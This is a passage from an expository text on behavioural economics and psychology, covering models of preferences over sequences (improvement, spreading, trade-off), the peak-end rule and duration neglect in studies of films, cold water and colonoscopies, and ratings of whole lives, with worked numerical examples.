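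However, the reversal occurs only if the person's wish for even spreading is stronger than her wish for improvement. In the three-weekend version, (1, 0, 2) beats (0, 1, 2) only if −σ is greater than β, and in the five-weekend version, −σ has to be more than 5/3 of β. Loewenstein and Prelec expected β to be greater than −σ. They suggest that people treat the even spread as a reference point and are loss-averse about deviations from it. Each unit of positive deviation adds β + σ to the value, and each unit of negative deviation subtracts β − σ. Loss aversion then means that β > −σ > 0, so improvement is attractive and decline is unattractive to a greater degree.

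But anyone who fits that description prefers (0, 1, 2) to (1, 0, 2), and so never shows the reversal that the model was meant to explain. The person in the table dislikes deviations in both directions, losing 0.2 for each positive unit and 0.4 for each negative one. Loewenstein and Prelec explain the reversal by an aversion to decline. With the lobster at the end, they argue, both schedules improve overall, so people are free to indulge on the first weekend. This makes sense psychologically, but the basic formula adds no value for indulging early. Someone with β = −σ, who is averse to decline and indifferent to improvement, is indifferent between the two schedules. She shows the reversal only if we add some impatience to the model.

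### Improvement alone is a weighted sum

For three periods, the deviations add up to u₃ − u₁. If σ is zero, the formula becomes

V = (1 − β)u₁ + u₂ + (1 + β)u₃

This is the earlier bonus for ending higher than one started, with β in place of 1, so it is also a weighted sum. For n periods, the weight on period t is 1 + β(t − (n + 1)/2), which increases by β each period. So someone who only wants improvement, in this sense, has an ordinary additive objective whose weights rise with time.

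These weights belong to positions in a sequence rather than to dates. The third weekend has a weight of 1 + β if it is the last of three, but 1 if it is the middle of five. Loewenstein and Prelec use this to explain why some people visit the abrasive aunt first when the two visits are a week apart, but not when they are 26 weeks apart. Their general model multiplies the position weights by an ordinary discount factor for the real delay. If β is 0.1, the first of two visits has a position weight of 0.95 and the second 1.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, next weekend has a weight of 1.04, more than this weekend's 0.95, so the friends go last. With a discount factor of 0.85, week 26 has a weight of only 0.89, so the friends go first. If both visits are half a year away, their discount factors are nearly equal and the friends go last again.

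We can't learn anything about σ from the aunt question. It has only two events, and swapping them changes the sign of the single deviation but not its size, so the spreading term is the same for both orders. An experiment needs at least three periods to detect a preference for spreading.

### How the spreading term breaks separability

Adding the lobster dinner on the third weekend raises the running total for an even spread by 2/3 after the first weekend and by 4/3 after the second. For (1, 0, 0), which was ahead of the even spread, this changes the deviations from −0.67 and −0.33 to 0 and 1. The absolute deviations still add up to 1, so the schedule is as uneven as before. For (0, 1, 0), the sum rises from 0.67 to 2. The dinner therefore makes only the second schedule less even, whereas in a weighted sum it would add the same amount to both.

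The absolute value causes this. For sequences that never get ahead of the even spread, such as (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), the absolute deviations equal the deviations, so the formula is again a weighted sum, with β + σ in place of β. Separability fails when we compare sequences on different sides of the even spread, or when a change in the common period moves one of them across it.

The model still satisfies a weaker form of separability. Suppose someone has a fixed list of chores for this month and a fixed list of outings for the next. Loewenstein and Prelec show that the best order for the outings does not depend on the order of the chores. Reordering doesn't change the total, so the even spread stays the same, and each month's deviations from it depend only on the order within that month. But replacing a chore with a holiday would change the total, which could change the best order for the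 outings.

The spreading term also pulls a single treat towards the middle of the period, where the absolute deviations are smallest. This could be why a two-year deadline led people to plan their restaurant dinners for later, if people without a deadline had a shorter period in mind. But the model doesn't determine how long that period is, so it can fit many different answers to such questions.

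### Ratings of five weekends

To test the formula, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 52 visitors to a Chicago science museum to imagine their next five weekends. One would be very enjoyable, two moderately enjoyable and two boring. Each visitor rated all 30 possible orders of these weekends, giving the best a 10 and the worst a 1. The researchers then estimated β and σ separately for each person.

β was positive for 77 percent of the visitors and σ was negative for 67 percent. The pattern that Loewenstein and Prelec expected from loss aversion, β > −σ > 0, fitted 22 of the 52, compared with the 6 or 7 they would expect by chance. The averages, 0.28 for β and −0.13 for σ, fit it too. None of these 22 would show the lobster reversal according to their own estimates. That doesn't contradict the dinner survey, in which only some respondents switched, but it does mean that the best-fitting group in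 this study isn't the group for whom Loewenstein and Prelec needed the spreading term.

The correlation between a visitor's ratings and the model's predictions averaged 0.60. For discounted utility, it averaged 0.38 if the discount factor could exceed 1, so that later weekends count for more, and 0.08 if it couldn't. Comparing 0.60 with 0.38 overstates the new model's advantage, because the new model was also fitted to how good each visitor considered a moderately enjoyable weekend. When Loewenstein and Prelec fixed that value halfway between boring and very enjoyable, as they did for discounted utility, the correlation fell to 0.52. The new model also uses one more adjustable number than discounted utility to describe a person's attitude to time. So most of the improvement over ordinary discounting, from 0.08 to 0.38, comes from letting the weights rise, and spreading accounts for at most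 the further increase to 0.52.

Neither this study nor the next measured how much enjoyment people would give up for a better shape. All 30 arrangements contain the same five weekends, so the total never varies. We can compare β with σ, but the ratings don't show how much either matters relative to U.

The formula also failed to predict the visitors' favourite arrangement, (1, 0, 1, 0, 2). They rated it 7.3 on average, but the formula predicted 6.0, its largest error. The formula's highest prediction was for (0, 0, 1, 1, 2), which the visitors rated 6.1. Its predictions were too high for all twelve arrangements with two boring weekends in a row, and most of all for (1, 1, 2, 0, 0). Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that people care about neighbouring weekends more than the formula's measure of spreading allows. The lobster dinners showed that a rule about neighbours can't fully explain people's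 preferences, and these ratings suggest the same of a rule about the whole sequence.

### Testing separability directly

Since every arrangement in the first study had the same five weekends, the researchers could not change one weekend while holding the others fixed. In a second study, 57 visitors rated 18 of the original sequences and 18 richer ones, each with two very enjoyable weekends and only one boring one. Loewenstein and Prelec made each rich sequence from a lean one by swapping the boring and very enjoyable weekends and then reversing the order. For example, (1, 0, 0, 1, 2) became (1, 2, 2, 1, 0) and then (0, 1, 2, 2, 1). Together, these steps leave the sum of deviations and the sum of absolute deviations unchanged, so the model predicts that the two sequences will get the same rating within their own sets.

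The two sequences in each pair ranked nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.95 between their average ranks across the 18 pairs. Three pairs differed by more than one rank. In two of these, the rich sequence ranked higher; it started and ended with a very enjoyable weekend, while the lean one started and ended with a boring weekend. Loewenstein and Prelec call the match strong evidence for their model, since it's far from obvious that (1, 1, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2, 1, 1) should rank equally well. But the match isn't evidence for the spreading term, because a weighted sum whose weights go up by the same amount each weekend also predicts it. Exchanging good and bad weekends reverses that sum's ranking of the sequences, and reversing the order of the weekends restores it.

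The test of separability is more informative. If a visitor prefers (1, 0, 0, 1, 2) to (2, 0, 0, 1, 1), separability requires her to prefer (1, 0, 2, 1, 2) to (2, 0, 2, 1, 1), because only the shared third weekend has changed. Loewenstein and Prelec ranked sets of sequences that all had a boring weekend in a given position, then ranked the same sequences with a very enjoyable weekend there. Under separability, the ranks should stay the same. They moved in the direction the model predicted in 29 of 36 comparisons, and in 13 of the 14 where the change was statistically significant.

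The clearest examples come from changing the fifth weekend. Among eight sequences ending in a boring weekend, the one that began 2, 1, 1, 0 had an average rank of 2.5 (higher is better). When all eight ended in a very enjoyable weekend, its rank rose to 3.8 because the good ending offset its earlier decline. The sequence that began 1, 1, 0, 2 fell from 5.5 to 4.1 because it already had a good weekend near the end. Separate tests for each position rejected separability for every weekend except the first.

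These results are harder to reconcile with a sum of momentary well-being than the dinner results are. The survey described the weekends only by how pleasurable they would be, so it's less natural to reply that the scores were wrong. That reply is still possible, because the instructions told visitors to think of something specific that they enjoyed, and someone who imagined two concerts a week apart may have expected the second to be less exciting.

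Loewenstein and Prelec list other limits. All the weekends were neutral or good, so the studies don't show how people would arrange losses. Every sequence also had the same length. Finally, the ratings concern plans, which people may not follow. Someone who plans to save the best weekend for last may give in and take it early, and if she does this repeatedly, she will end up with the declining sequence she wanted to avoid.

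### A rival model for money

*Tradeoffs Between Sequences* (Read and Scholten, 2012) proposes a different model, the trade-off model, for valuing sequences of two payments. In this model, a person adds up the payments and then values the total. She also works out an average delay, giving larger payments more weight. For example, she treats $500 today and $30 in two months roughly as $530 in half a month. When she compares two sequences, she weighs any advantage in the total against any disadvantage in the average delay. She also dislikes unequal payments, so the model still uses a spreading term. It omits improvement because Read and Scholten found no sign of it in choices between pairs of payments.

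This model also violates separability, but for a different reason from the Loewenstein-Prelec model. A payment that both options share changes both average delays, and it can change them by different amounts. Read and Scholten designed an experiment around this. They asked 132 people to choose between $300 today and $400 in 50 weeks, and 20 percent chose the $400. Then they added $350 in four weeks to both options:

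- $300 today and $350 in four weeks
- $350 in four weeks and $400 in 50 weeks

Both options now rise by $50 and are equally uneven, so the Loewenstein-Prelec model adds the same amount to each and predicts no change. (This is exact only if the value of money is proportional to its amount over this range.) In the trade-off model, the average delay goes up from 0 to 2 weeks for the first option and down from 50 to about 28 for the second. The wait for the larger total now looks much shorter, and 27 percent chose it. The change is in the direction the trade-off model predicts, but it is small and only just significant at the 5 percent level.

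Scholten and colleagues later revised the model, dropping the separate spreading term and weighting each date by the value accumulated by then. If value is proportional to money, $500 after one year and another $500 after three have a weighted average delay of (500 × 1 + 1,000 × 3)/1,500, or 2.33 years. This is longer than the two-year wait for a single $1,000, so the revised model can explain why the single payment is popular.

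The revised model also explains an effect of mentioning zeros. People choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one in a year become more patient if the first option includes the words "and £0 in one year", but hardly change if the second includes "£0 today". In the revised model, the later zero gives the first option an average delay of half a year, because the money already received still counts at that date. The earlier zero changes nothing, because nothing has accumulated yet. The Loewenstein-Prelec model can't explain the difference if people fill in the missing zeros, because they would then compare the same pair of sequences whichever zero was mentioned. If people don't fill them in, the model can explain the difference, but only for those who like improvement. Most people choosing between unlabelled payments prefer the larger one first.

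Scholten and colleagues compared the revised trade-off model with discounted utility and with two versions of the Loewenstein-Prelec model, one in which people fill in unmentioned zeros and one in which they don't. Participants made 26 choices between payment plans spread over three dates. Averaged over participants, the probability of the trade-off model given their choices was 0.54 in a study of 520 people and 0.53 in one of 848. The two Loewenstein-Prelec versions had a combined probability of 0.28 and 0.29 in those studies. In a smaller study, in which students could win credit for their campus cards, the trade-off model had 0.36 and the two versions together had 0.35, though including two versions also doubled the Loewenstein-Prelec model's starting probability. In most questions, discounting and average delay favoured different plans, so the questions tested the trade-off model more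 sharply against discounting than against the Loewenstein-Prelec model. When Scholten and colleagues added a model of purely random choice, it came second in both of the larger studies.

These results don't carry over to the choices between weekends. The trade-off model can't assign a value without a total, and people can't add a French dinner to a lobster dinner the way they add $300 to $350. Read and Scholten accept that they would have to revise the model for such outcomes, and perhaps restore the preference for improvement. The Loewenstein-Prelec formula covers both kinds of choice, but only with different parameter values. Among the people whose choices between payments it described best, β was typically negative, which indicates a dislike of improvement rather than the liking for it found in the weekend choices.

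## How people rate an experience once it is over

The museum visitors who rated five weekends had only imagined them. Psychologists have also asked people to rate films, noises and medical procedures they had just experienced. In many of these studies, people also reported how they felt from moment to moment, so we can compare their overall ratings with those reports.

The best-known result is the peak-end rule, according to which a retrospective rating follows the most intense moment of an experience and its last moment. In its simplest form, the rule takes the average of the two:

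rating = (peak + end) / 2

A related result is duration neglect, which means that the length of an experience has little effect on its rating.

Suppose a patient reports her pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10. Her reports are (8, 8) during one treatment and (8, 8, 5) during another. The totals are 16 and 21, so the longer treatment is worse by that measure. The peak-end rule instead averages the worst report and the last one, which gives (8 + 8)/2 = 8 for the shorter treatment and (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 for the longer one. By this rule, she will remember the longer treatment as less bad, even though it contains all the pain of the shorter one plus another minute of pain. Giving different minutes different weights in the total can't remove this conflict, because the third minute makes the total worse whatever positive weight it has.

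But a plain average also favours the longer treatment, (8, 8, 5), which averages 7 against 8 for the shorter one. So if people prefer (8, 8, 5), they aren't adding up their pain, but they might be averaging it, and a plain average ignores order just as a plain sum does. A better test of whether order matters is to compare (8, 8, 5) with (5, 8, 8). Both sum to 21 and average 7, but the peak-end rule gives them 6.5 and 8. The most famous experiments changed how long an experience lasted rather than the order of its parts, so they are better evidence about whether people add up their pain than about whether order matters.

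Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe an early test by Varey and Kahneman. People read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly made every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less bad than 2, 5, 8. The average of the peak and final ratings accounted for 94 percent of the variance in their judgments, and length accounted for only another 3 percent. These people only read the ratings and did not feel the discomfort themselves. In 2009, Liersch and McKenzie reported that people neglected duration when they saw an experience as a list of numbers, but not when they saw it as a graph.

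### Short and long films

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (1993), Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 Berkeley students six pleasant films, including one of penguins diving off a glacier, and six unpleasant ones, including one of an amputation. Each student saw half of the films at full length, roughly one to two minutes, and the other half cut to about a third of that. While watching, the students moved a knob to show how they felt, with seven steps in each direction from neutral. After each film, they marked a line to show how much pleasure or displeasure it had given them overall.

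On a scale from 0 to 100, the students rated their displeasure at an average of 65 for the full-length unpleasant films and 55 for the short versions. But the long versions also came to feel worse while the students were watching. Ratings of the worst moment averaged −4.6 in the long versions and −3.3 in the short ones. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman accounted for how the students felt at the worst moment and at the end, a film's length had almost no connection with its displeasure rating.

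The pleasant films averaged 53 at full length and 50 when cut, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who saw the full film of waves breaking on a beach rated it 45, and those who saw the short version rated it 51, although the average feeling stayed positive throughout. If the students had been adding up their pleasure, they should have rated the longer version higher. They did notice the difference in length, since they estimated that the long films lasted about twice as long as the short ones.

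These results are hard to explain if the students added up their feelings from moment to moment, but they don't show whether the students relied on the peak and the end or on something like an average. Fredrickson and Kahneman deliberately chose films without a plot, in which the mood stayed much the same, so the peak, the end and the average were close together. For the unpleasant films, the correlation between peak and end was 0.91. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the average feeling during each film and reported that it added no new information.

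In a second study, 96 students ranked the films to help the researchers put together a pleasant and an unpleasant videotape for other people. Half of them knew about this task before they watched, and the other half ranked the films from memory. The correlation between the length of an unpleasant film and its ranking was 0.24 in the first group and 0.12 in the second, a difference that was only marginally significant. Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest that people remember a film's images longer than they remember their impatience for it to end.

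Another interpretation, from Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, is that the students may have assumed the researchers would decide themselves how much of each film to use. In that case, a ranking that ignored length would have been the most helpful.

### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman and colleagues tested whether people would choose to repeat the more painful of two experiences because they remembered it as the milder one. They had 32 male students hold one hand in water at 14°C for a minute, which is moderately painful. In another trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for a minute and kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most of them still found unpleasant. The students expected a third trial, and when they were asked which of the first two to repeat, 22 of the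 32 chose the longer one. When the researchers repeated the experiment without asking students to report their discomfort during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the longer one.

The reports from the first experiment show why. On a scale from 0 to 14, the students' discomfort averaged 8.3 after a minute of the longer trial and then fell by 2.7. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial. Only 5 of the other 11, who reported little or no improvement, chose it. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, because without an improvement the two trials have the same peak and the same end. Averaging the discomfort over each trial would predict it too, but a student who added up his discomfort would have chosen the shorter trial in either case.

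Ariely and Loewenstein point out that people can make such choices without neglecting duration. Suppose someone rates an experience by adding up her discomfort in each minute, then adding the change from the second-to-last minute to the last, so that an experience counts as worse if it is getting worse when it stops. The series 2, 5, 8 scores 15 + 3 = 18, and 2, 5, 8, 4 scores 19 − 4 = 15. She prefers the longer series because its score is lower, even though every minute of discomfort counts in full.

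The students answered a questionnaire after choosing, and their answers give some support to the original interpretation. Their choices correlated 0.80 with which trial they thought had caused more discomfort overall, but only 0.16 with which they thought had lasted longer. However, six of the 32 students thought the longer trial was the shorter one, and another nine noticed no difference in length. So nearly half may have failed to notice the extra 30 seconds rather than disregarded them, unless choosing the longer trial made it seem shorter in retrospect.

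Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. None of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. They are probably right, but they didn't test this.

### Colonoscopies with a milder ending

In 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman published a study of 154 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, in which shock waves break up kidney stones. The patients reported their pain during the procedure and rated the total pain afterwards. Their ratings of the total were strongly related to the worst pain and to the pain in the last three minutes. According to Ariely and Loewenstein, the ratings were not significantly correlated with the procedure's length, although the colonoscopies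 took between 4 and 67 minutes. Kahneman and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the colonoscopy study, report that the same pattern held a month later and in doctors' and nurses' ratings of the patients' discomfort.

Patients whose colonoscopies happen to end gently may differ from other patients in ways that also affect their ratings. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, therefore assigned the ending at random. For about half of the 682 patients, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 for these patients and 2.5 for the others. The patients with the milder ending rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others. When asked to rank the colonoscopy against experiences such as a visit to the dentist, they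 also ranked it as less unpleasant than the other patients did.

The peak-end rule fits the gap between the two groups' ratings better than average pain does. Peak pain averaged 8.0 in the group with the milder ending and 8.1 in the other, so the rule gives scores of 4.85 and 5.3. That gap of 0.45 is close to the actual gap of 0.5. Average pain during the procedure was 3.5 and 3.7, so if patients simply reported their average, the gap should have been about 0.2. The ratings varied so much from patient to patient that a true gap of 0.2 is still possible.

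The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment against the idea that people rate an experience by adding up its pain. The procedure averaged 27.6 minutes in the group with the milder ending and 26.8 minutes in the other. Multiplying the average length by the average pain gives totals of about 97 and 99, a safe shortcut because longer procedures were neither more nor less painful per minute. The extra time must have added some pain for the patients who had it, but not enough to give their group the higher total. Patients who added up their pain perfectly would therefore have given similar ratings in both groups.

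Redelmeier and colleagues also wanted to know whether a better memory would make patients more willing to come back. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53 percent of those with the milder ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 percent of the others. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one and whether the doctor found anything abnormal. After the adjustment, the milder ending raised the odds of returning by 41 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 96 percent).

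Adjusting the results was reasonable because, by chance, more of the patients with the ordinary ending had had a colonoscopy before and more had abnormal findings, both of which make a return visit more likely. But the researchers chose the three factors they adjusted for because those factors predicted return visits in the trial's own data, and even after the adjustment the result only just reached significance. Patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst experience on the list did return less often than those who ranked it as the least bad, at 45 against 64 percent. So memory may well affect whether people return, but a change of half a point on a ten-point scale is probably too small to make much difference.

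### Is it the peak and the end, or the average?

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on how people rate experiences afterwards. They found a correlation of 0.58 between these ratings and the peak and end of an experience (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). The peak and end predicted ratings better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the overall trend or the amount of variation did. Duration had essentially no effect.

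However, the average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well as the peak and end did. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence that people's ratings don't grow with the length of an experience, but much weaker evidence that people base them on two moments and ignore the rest. The peak and the end are part of the average, and in a steady experience all three are nearly the same. In the colonoscopy trial, patients' ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with their average pain, 0.44 with their peak pain and 0.33 with their pain in the last three minutes. The correlation with pain in the first three minutes was almost the same as for the last three, at 0.32.

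To test whether order matters, Ariely and Loewenstein used annoying high-pitched sounds with the same average and maximum loudness. The sounds got louder, got quieter, got louder and then quieter, or got quieter and then louder. People found the sounds that ended quietly less annoying than those that ended loudly, whether they rated the sounds, put a price on hearing them again or chose between them. Ariely and Loewenstein picked sounds because people hardly get used to them, so it's hard to argue that the loud part was less annoying when it came first. An equally weighted sum of momentary annoyance can't explain the result, but a sum that gives the last few seconds more weight can, since the experiment didn't test separability.

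The last moment doesn't always count for more. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an experiment in which students talked to a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Some believed they would meet again another day, and others believed they would not. Students who thought the relationship was over gave it ratings that closely matched how they had felt in the last session, but those who expected to meet again did not. The last session was equally recent for both groups, so it mattered because it was an ending, not because it was recent.

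In another study they describe, people waited in a simulated queue. Those who joined an unusually short queue felt good for quite a while, even when it moved slowly, until they gave up hope of a short wait. Their overall ratings reflected only the disappointment at the end. Fredrickson (2002), in *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences*, calls the evidence for the peak-end rule robust but qualified, and proposes that researchers study what particular moments mean to people personally.

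Most of these experiments involved a single kind of experience that lasted a few minutes. A day or a holiday contains many episodes, some good and some bad, so it isn't obvious which is the peak. Miron-Shatz found in 2009 that people's ratings of experiences with several episodes were related to the lowest point, but not to the highest or the last.

Li and Lapate showed 60 students sequences of four to seven clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant. Each sequence lasted between 6 and 32 seconds. When the students rated a sequence overall, they gave extra weight to the peak and the end, mainly because of the negative moments. The end mattered more in longer sequences. Students who overestimated how much of a sequence had been unpleasant gave less accurate overall ratings.

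Li and Lapate describe this as a peak-end effect without duration neglect, but they use "duration neglect" in a different sense from Fredrickson and Kahneman. In Li and Lapate's study, a clip that took up more of a sequence had more influence on the rating. The rating is still a kind of average, in which each clip counts in proportion to its share of the time. If every clip were twice as long, the average would be the same but the sum would double. So people can track how long the good and bad parts last relative to each other without adding anything up.

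### When people take length into account

People may leave length out of a rating because they think the question isn't about length. Ariely and Loewenstein imagine a colleague asking how you would rate your trip to the Grand Canyon. If you spent two slightly pleasant weeks there and call the trip wonderful because the pleasure added up, you will mislead her. She wants to know what it is like to be there, and she can decide how long to stay.

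The same applies to what people remember for their own use. A shopper who remembers the price of apples per kilo can work out the cost of any quantity, but one who remembers the total she spent last time also needs to remember how many kilos she bought. Similarly, someone who remembers how painful a procedure was per minute can allow for the length of the next one when she decides whether to have it.

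If this is right, people should pay more attention to length when they make decisions than when they give ratings, and also when they have something to compare an experience with. Ariely and Loewenstein tested this in four experiments with the same 27 sounds, which lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. The numbers below show how strongly each feature of a sound affected people's responses, on a common scale:

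| What people did | Peak | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated each sound by itself | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Named a price for hearing it again | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Rated it against a standard sound | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chose between it and the standard sound | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Length had little effect only when people rated each sound by itself, which is how most earlier studies measured duration neglect. The numbers would have been different if the sounds had varied more in length or less in loudness, so we can't conclude that length generally matters about as much as the ending. People also heard 27 sounds in a row, which probably drew their attention to the differences in length. But this was true of all four experiments, so it can't explain why length mattered more in three of them.

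The cold-water experiment also asked people to choose, and most of them still chose the longer trial. But these students had been through only two trials, didn't know in advance that the trials would differ, and had seven minutes of other work after each one. Kahneman and colleagues thought duration would matter when an experience was much longer or shorter than people expected, and never claimed that people always neglect it. Familiarity may make duration matter more for a similar reason. The encyclopedia article *Duration neglect* lists it among the things that give people a frame of reference for how long an experience lasted. For example, a commuter who usually gets home in half an hour knows that an hour is a long time.

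Even when people take length into account, they may not do it by adding up moments. In a sum, ten more seconds of a sound with an annoyance of 8 are twice as bad as ten more seconds of a sound with an annoyance of 4. Ariely and Loewenstein describe experiments by Schreiber and Kahneman in which people rated longer unpleasant sounds as worse, but the effect of the extra time didn't depend on how unpleasant the sound was. Someone who judged electric shocks this way would be no keener to shorten a strong shock than a weak one.

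### The argument for summing experienced utility

In 1997, Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin argued that the value of an experience is its experienced utility, meaning the pleasure or pain felt at each moment, summed over time. Ariely and Loewenstein explain that, on this view, it is a mistake when rating or choosing experiences to give too little weight to duration or any extra weight to the peak, the end or the trend.

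Fredrickson and Kahneman illustrate the case for summing with a series of painful daily injections. They ask how much worse it is to have nine injections than seven. Anyone who answers that the difference is the pain of the eighth and ninth, they say, is committed to adding. The same reasoning applies to the earlier injections, so the total is the sum of the pain of each one.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The pain scores have to include everything that makes a moment good or bad, such as dread before an injection and relief after it. They also need a true zero, so that an uneventful hour adds nothing, and a given amount of pain has to count the same whenever it occurs. The most contentious assumption is separability, which here means that the eighth and ninth injections make the whole series worse by exactly as much as they hurt, whatever the first seven were like. A person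 who cares about the shape of the series can agree that the last two injections make it worse without agreeing that they do so by exactly the amount they hurt.

Kahneman and colleagues also appeal to a weaker principle, temporal monotonicity, which holds that adding moments of pain to the end of an experience can only make it worse and adding moments of pleasure must make it better. The peak-end rule violates this principle, but so does a plain average, and many rules that satisfy it aren't sums of momentary pain. Suppose someone rates how bad an experience is by adding its total pain to the pain of its worst moment. Extra moments of pain always raise this score, as when (8, 8) scores 24 and (8, 8, 5) scores 29. But the rule isn't separable, because changing the third moment from 0 to 10 in two experiences can reverse which one is worse. (8, 0, 0) scores 16 and (5, 4, 0) scores 14, whereas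 (8, 0, 10) scores 28 and (5, 4, 10) scores 29. We can therefore agree that the students in the cold-water experiment made a mistake and still deny that the badness of an experience is the sum of its momentary pain.

Ariely and Loewenstein make two objections to treating departures from the sum as mistakes. One is that people also get pleasure and pain from looking forward to an experience and from remembering it. A patient might reasonably prefer a longer colonoscopy with a gentle ending if she will remember it more fondly or dread the next one less. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin recognised this. The sum can include the effects of memory, just as it can include savouring and dread, but it must then continue after the procedure is over. The objection also does little to defend the students' choices in the cold-water experiment, since Kahneman and colleagues found no sign that the students were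 accepting more pain to have a better memory.

Ariely and Loewenstein also object that people don't find summing compelling as a principle. When people learn that their preferences are intransitive (they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), they usually want to change them. But people who prefer improving sequences tend to keep that preference even after researchers explain the case against it. Ariely and Loewenstein's example, the wage survey, is a poor test of preferences about well-being, but it is reasonable to ask whether people stand by a preference once they understand it.

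Duration neglect does worse on that test than the preference for improvement. One student in the cold-water experiment, after comparing how long the two trials had lasted, muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. Kahneman and colleagues see a harder problem in medicine. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve their memory of a procedure. But patients who had been through the procedure with and without the extra pain would generally prefer to repeat the longer version, and we usually trust people more when they have tried both options. The researchers leave open which preference a doctor should follow. It would help to know what patients choose after trying both versions and being reminded how long each took.

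## How people rate the whole lives of others

Because people can't rate their own lives after they die, psychologists who want judgments of complete lives describe an invented person's life in a few sentences, including the death, and ask readers how good the life was.

Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, report three such studies. Readers rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than one that went on for some additional, mildly pleasant years. The researchers call this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. Readers also considered a terrible life more desirable if it went on for some additional, moderately bad years than if it ended abruptly. The researchers call this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps. Throughout the studies, readers neglected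 how long a life lasted, as people often neglect duration when they rate films and medical procedures.

Daniel Kahneman discusses one of the invented people, a woman named Jen, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. According to *Life as a Story*, Margin Notes' online summary of the chapter, readers found Jen's happy life no more desirable when it lasted 60 years than when it lasted 30. Adding five "slightly happy" years lowered their ratings of the total happiness in her life. Extra happy years can't reduce that total, so readers seem to have judged something else even when asked for the total.

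### Why adding up the years can't produce both effects

Suppose we score each year of a life from 0 to 10. Thirty years at 9 add up to 270, and another five at 6 bring the sum to 300, so anyone who adds up the scores should rate the longer life higher. But the extra years lower the average from 9 to about 8.6. Averaging also explains the ratings of the terrible life, because adding five years at 4 to thirty years at 1 raises the average from 1 to about 1.4.

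Someone who believes in adding might reply that the scale starts in the wrong place. Perhaps a year at 6 is pleasant but not good enough to improve a life, and should count as negative. We can represent this by subtracting a zero point from every year's score before adding. These are the sums for three different zero points:

| Zero point | 30 years at 9 | The same, then 5 at 6 | 30 years at 1 | The same, then 5 at 4 |
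|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 300 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 | 120 | 125 | −120 | −125 |
| 7 | 60 | 55 | −180 | −195 |

With a zero point of 7, the extra years make both the wonderful life and the terrible life worse, which produces the James Dean effect but not the Solzhenitsyn effect. With a zero point of 0, the extra years improve both lives, which produces only the Solzhenitsyn effect. A zero point of 5 produces neither effect.

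No other zero point can produce both effects. Let p be the score of a mildly pleasant year, b the score of a moderately bad one and z the zero point. Each extra mildly pleasant year adds p − z to the wonderful life, and each extra moderately bad year adds b − z to the terrible one. The James Dean effect requires p < z, and the Solzhenitsyn effect requires z < b. Together they imply p < b, so a mildly pleasant year would have to be worse than a moderately bad one. Weighting the years by date doesn't help, because multiplying p − z or b − z by a positive weight doesn't change its sign. Letting readers have different zero points doesn't help either. If each reader's rating is proportional to her sum, the change in the average rating depends on the average zero point, which would again have to be above p and below b.

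Duration neglect is just as hard to explain by adding up yearly scores. Jen's 60 happy years would total twice as much as her 30, unless her yearly score happened to equal the zero point, making both totals zero.

A sum can produce both effects if the last year of a life gets extra weight. With a zero point of 5 and the last year counted eleven times, the wonderful life scores 160 if it ends after 30 years and 135 if it goes on for five more, and the terrible life scores −160 and −135. But year 30 counts eleven times in the shorter life and only once in the longer one, so its weight depends on whether any years follow it, not just on its date. The rule also rates 60 years at 9 much higher than 30 years at 9 (280 against 160), which doesn't fit the ratings of Jen's life.

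Scoring each year relative to the years before it might reconcile these ratings with a sum, but it wouldn't explain duration neglect. A mildly pleasant year might feel like a loss after thirty wonderful ones, and a moderately bad year might come as a relief after thirty terrible ones. However, a reader who thinks the mildly pleasant years felt bad is no longer rating the life described.

These results don't show that readers care about order, since a plain average ignores it. Better evidence comes from lives in which the milder years fell in the middle. In the example, five years at 6 add the same amount to the sum and lead to the same average wherever they come in the life. Yet Diener and colleagues found that moderately intense years had weaker effects in the middle of a life than at the end. Readers apparently use something like an average that gives extra weight to the ending. When two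 lives are equally long, a sum that gives later years more weight can rank them in the same way. The finding about the middle years therefore counts only against equal weights, whereas the other results count against any sum of fixed yearly scores whose weights are positive and depend only on the date.

### Events after death

If endings matter so much, events after a person's death might also affect how people rate that person's life. Rozin and Stellar tested this in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (2009). They had 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 18 short life stories and rate each life from 0 to 100 for how good it was, how much happiness it contained and how much unhappiness.

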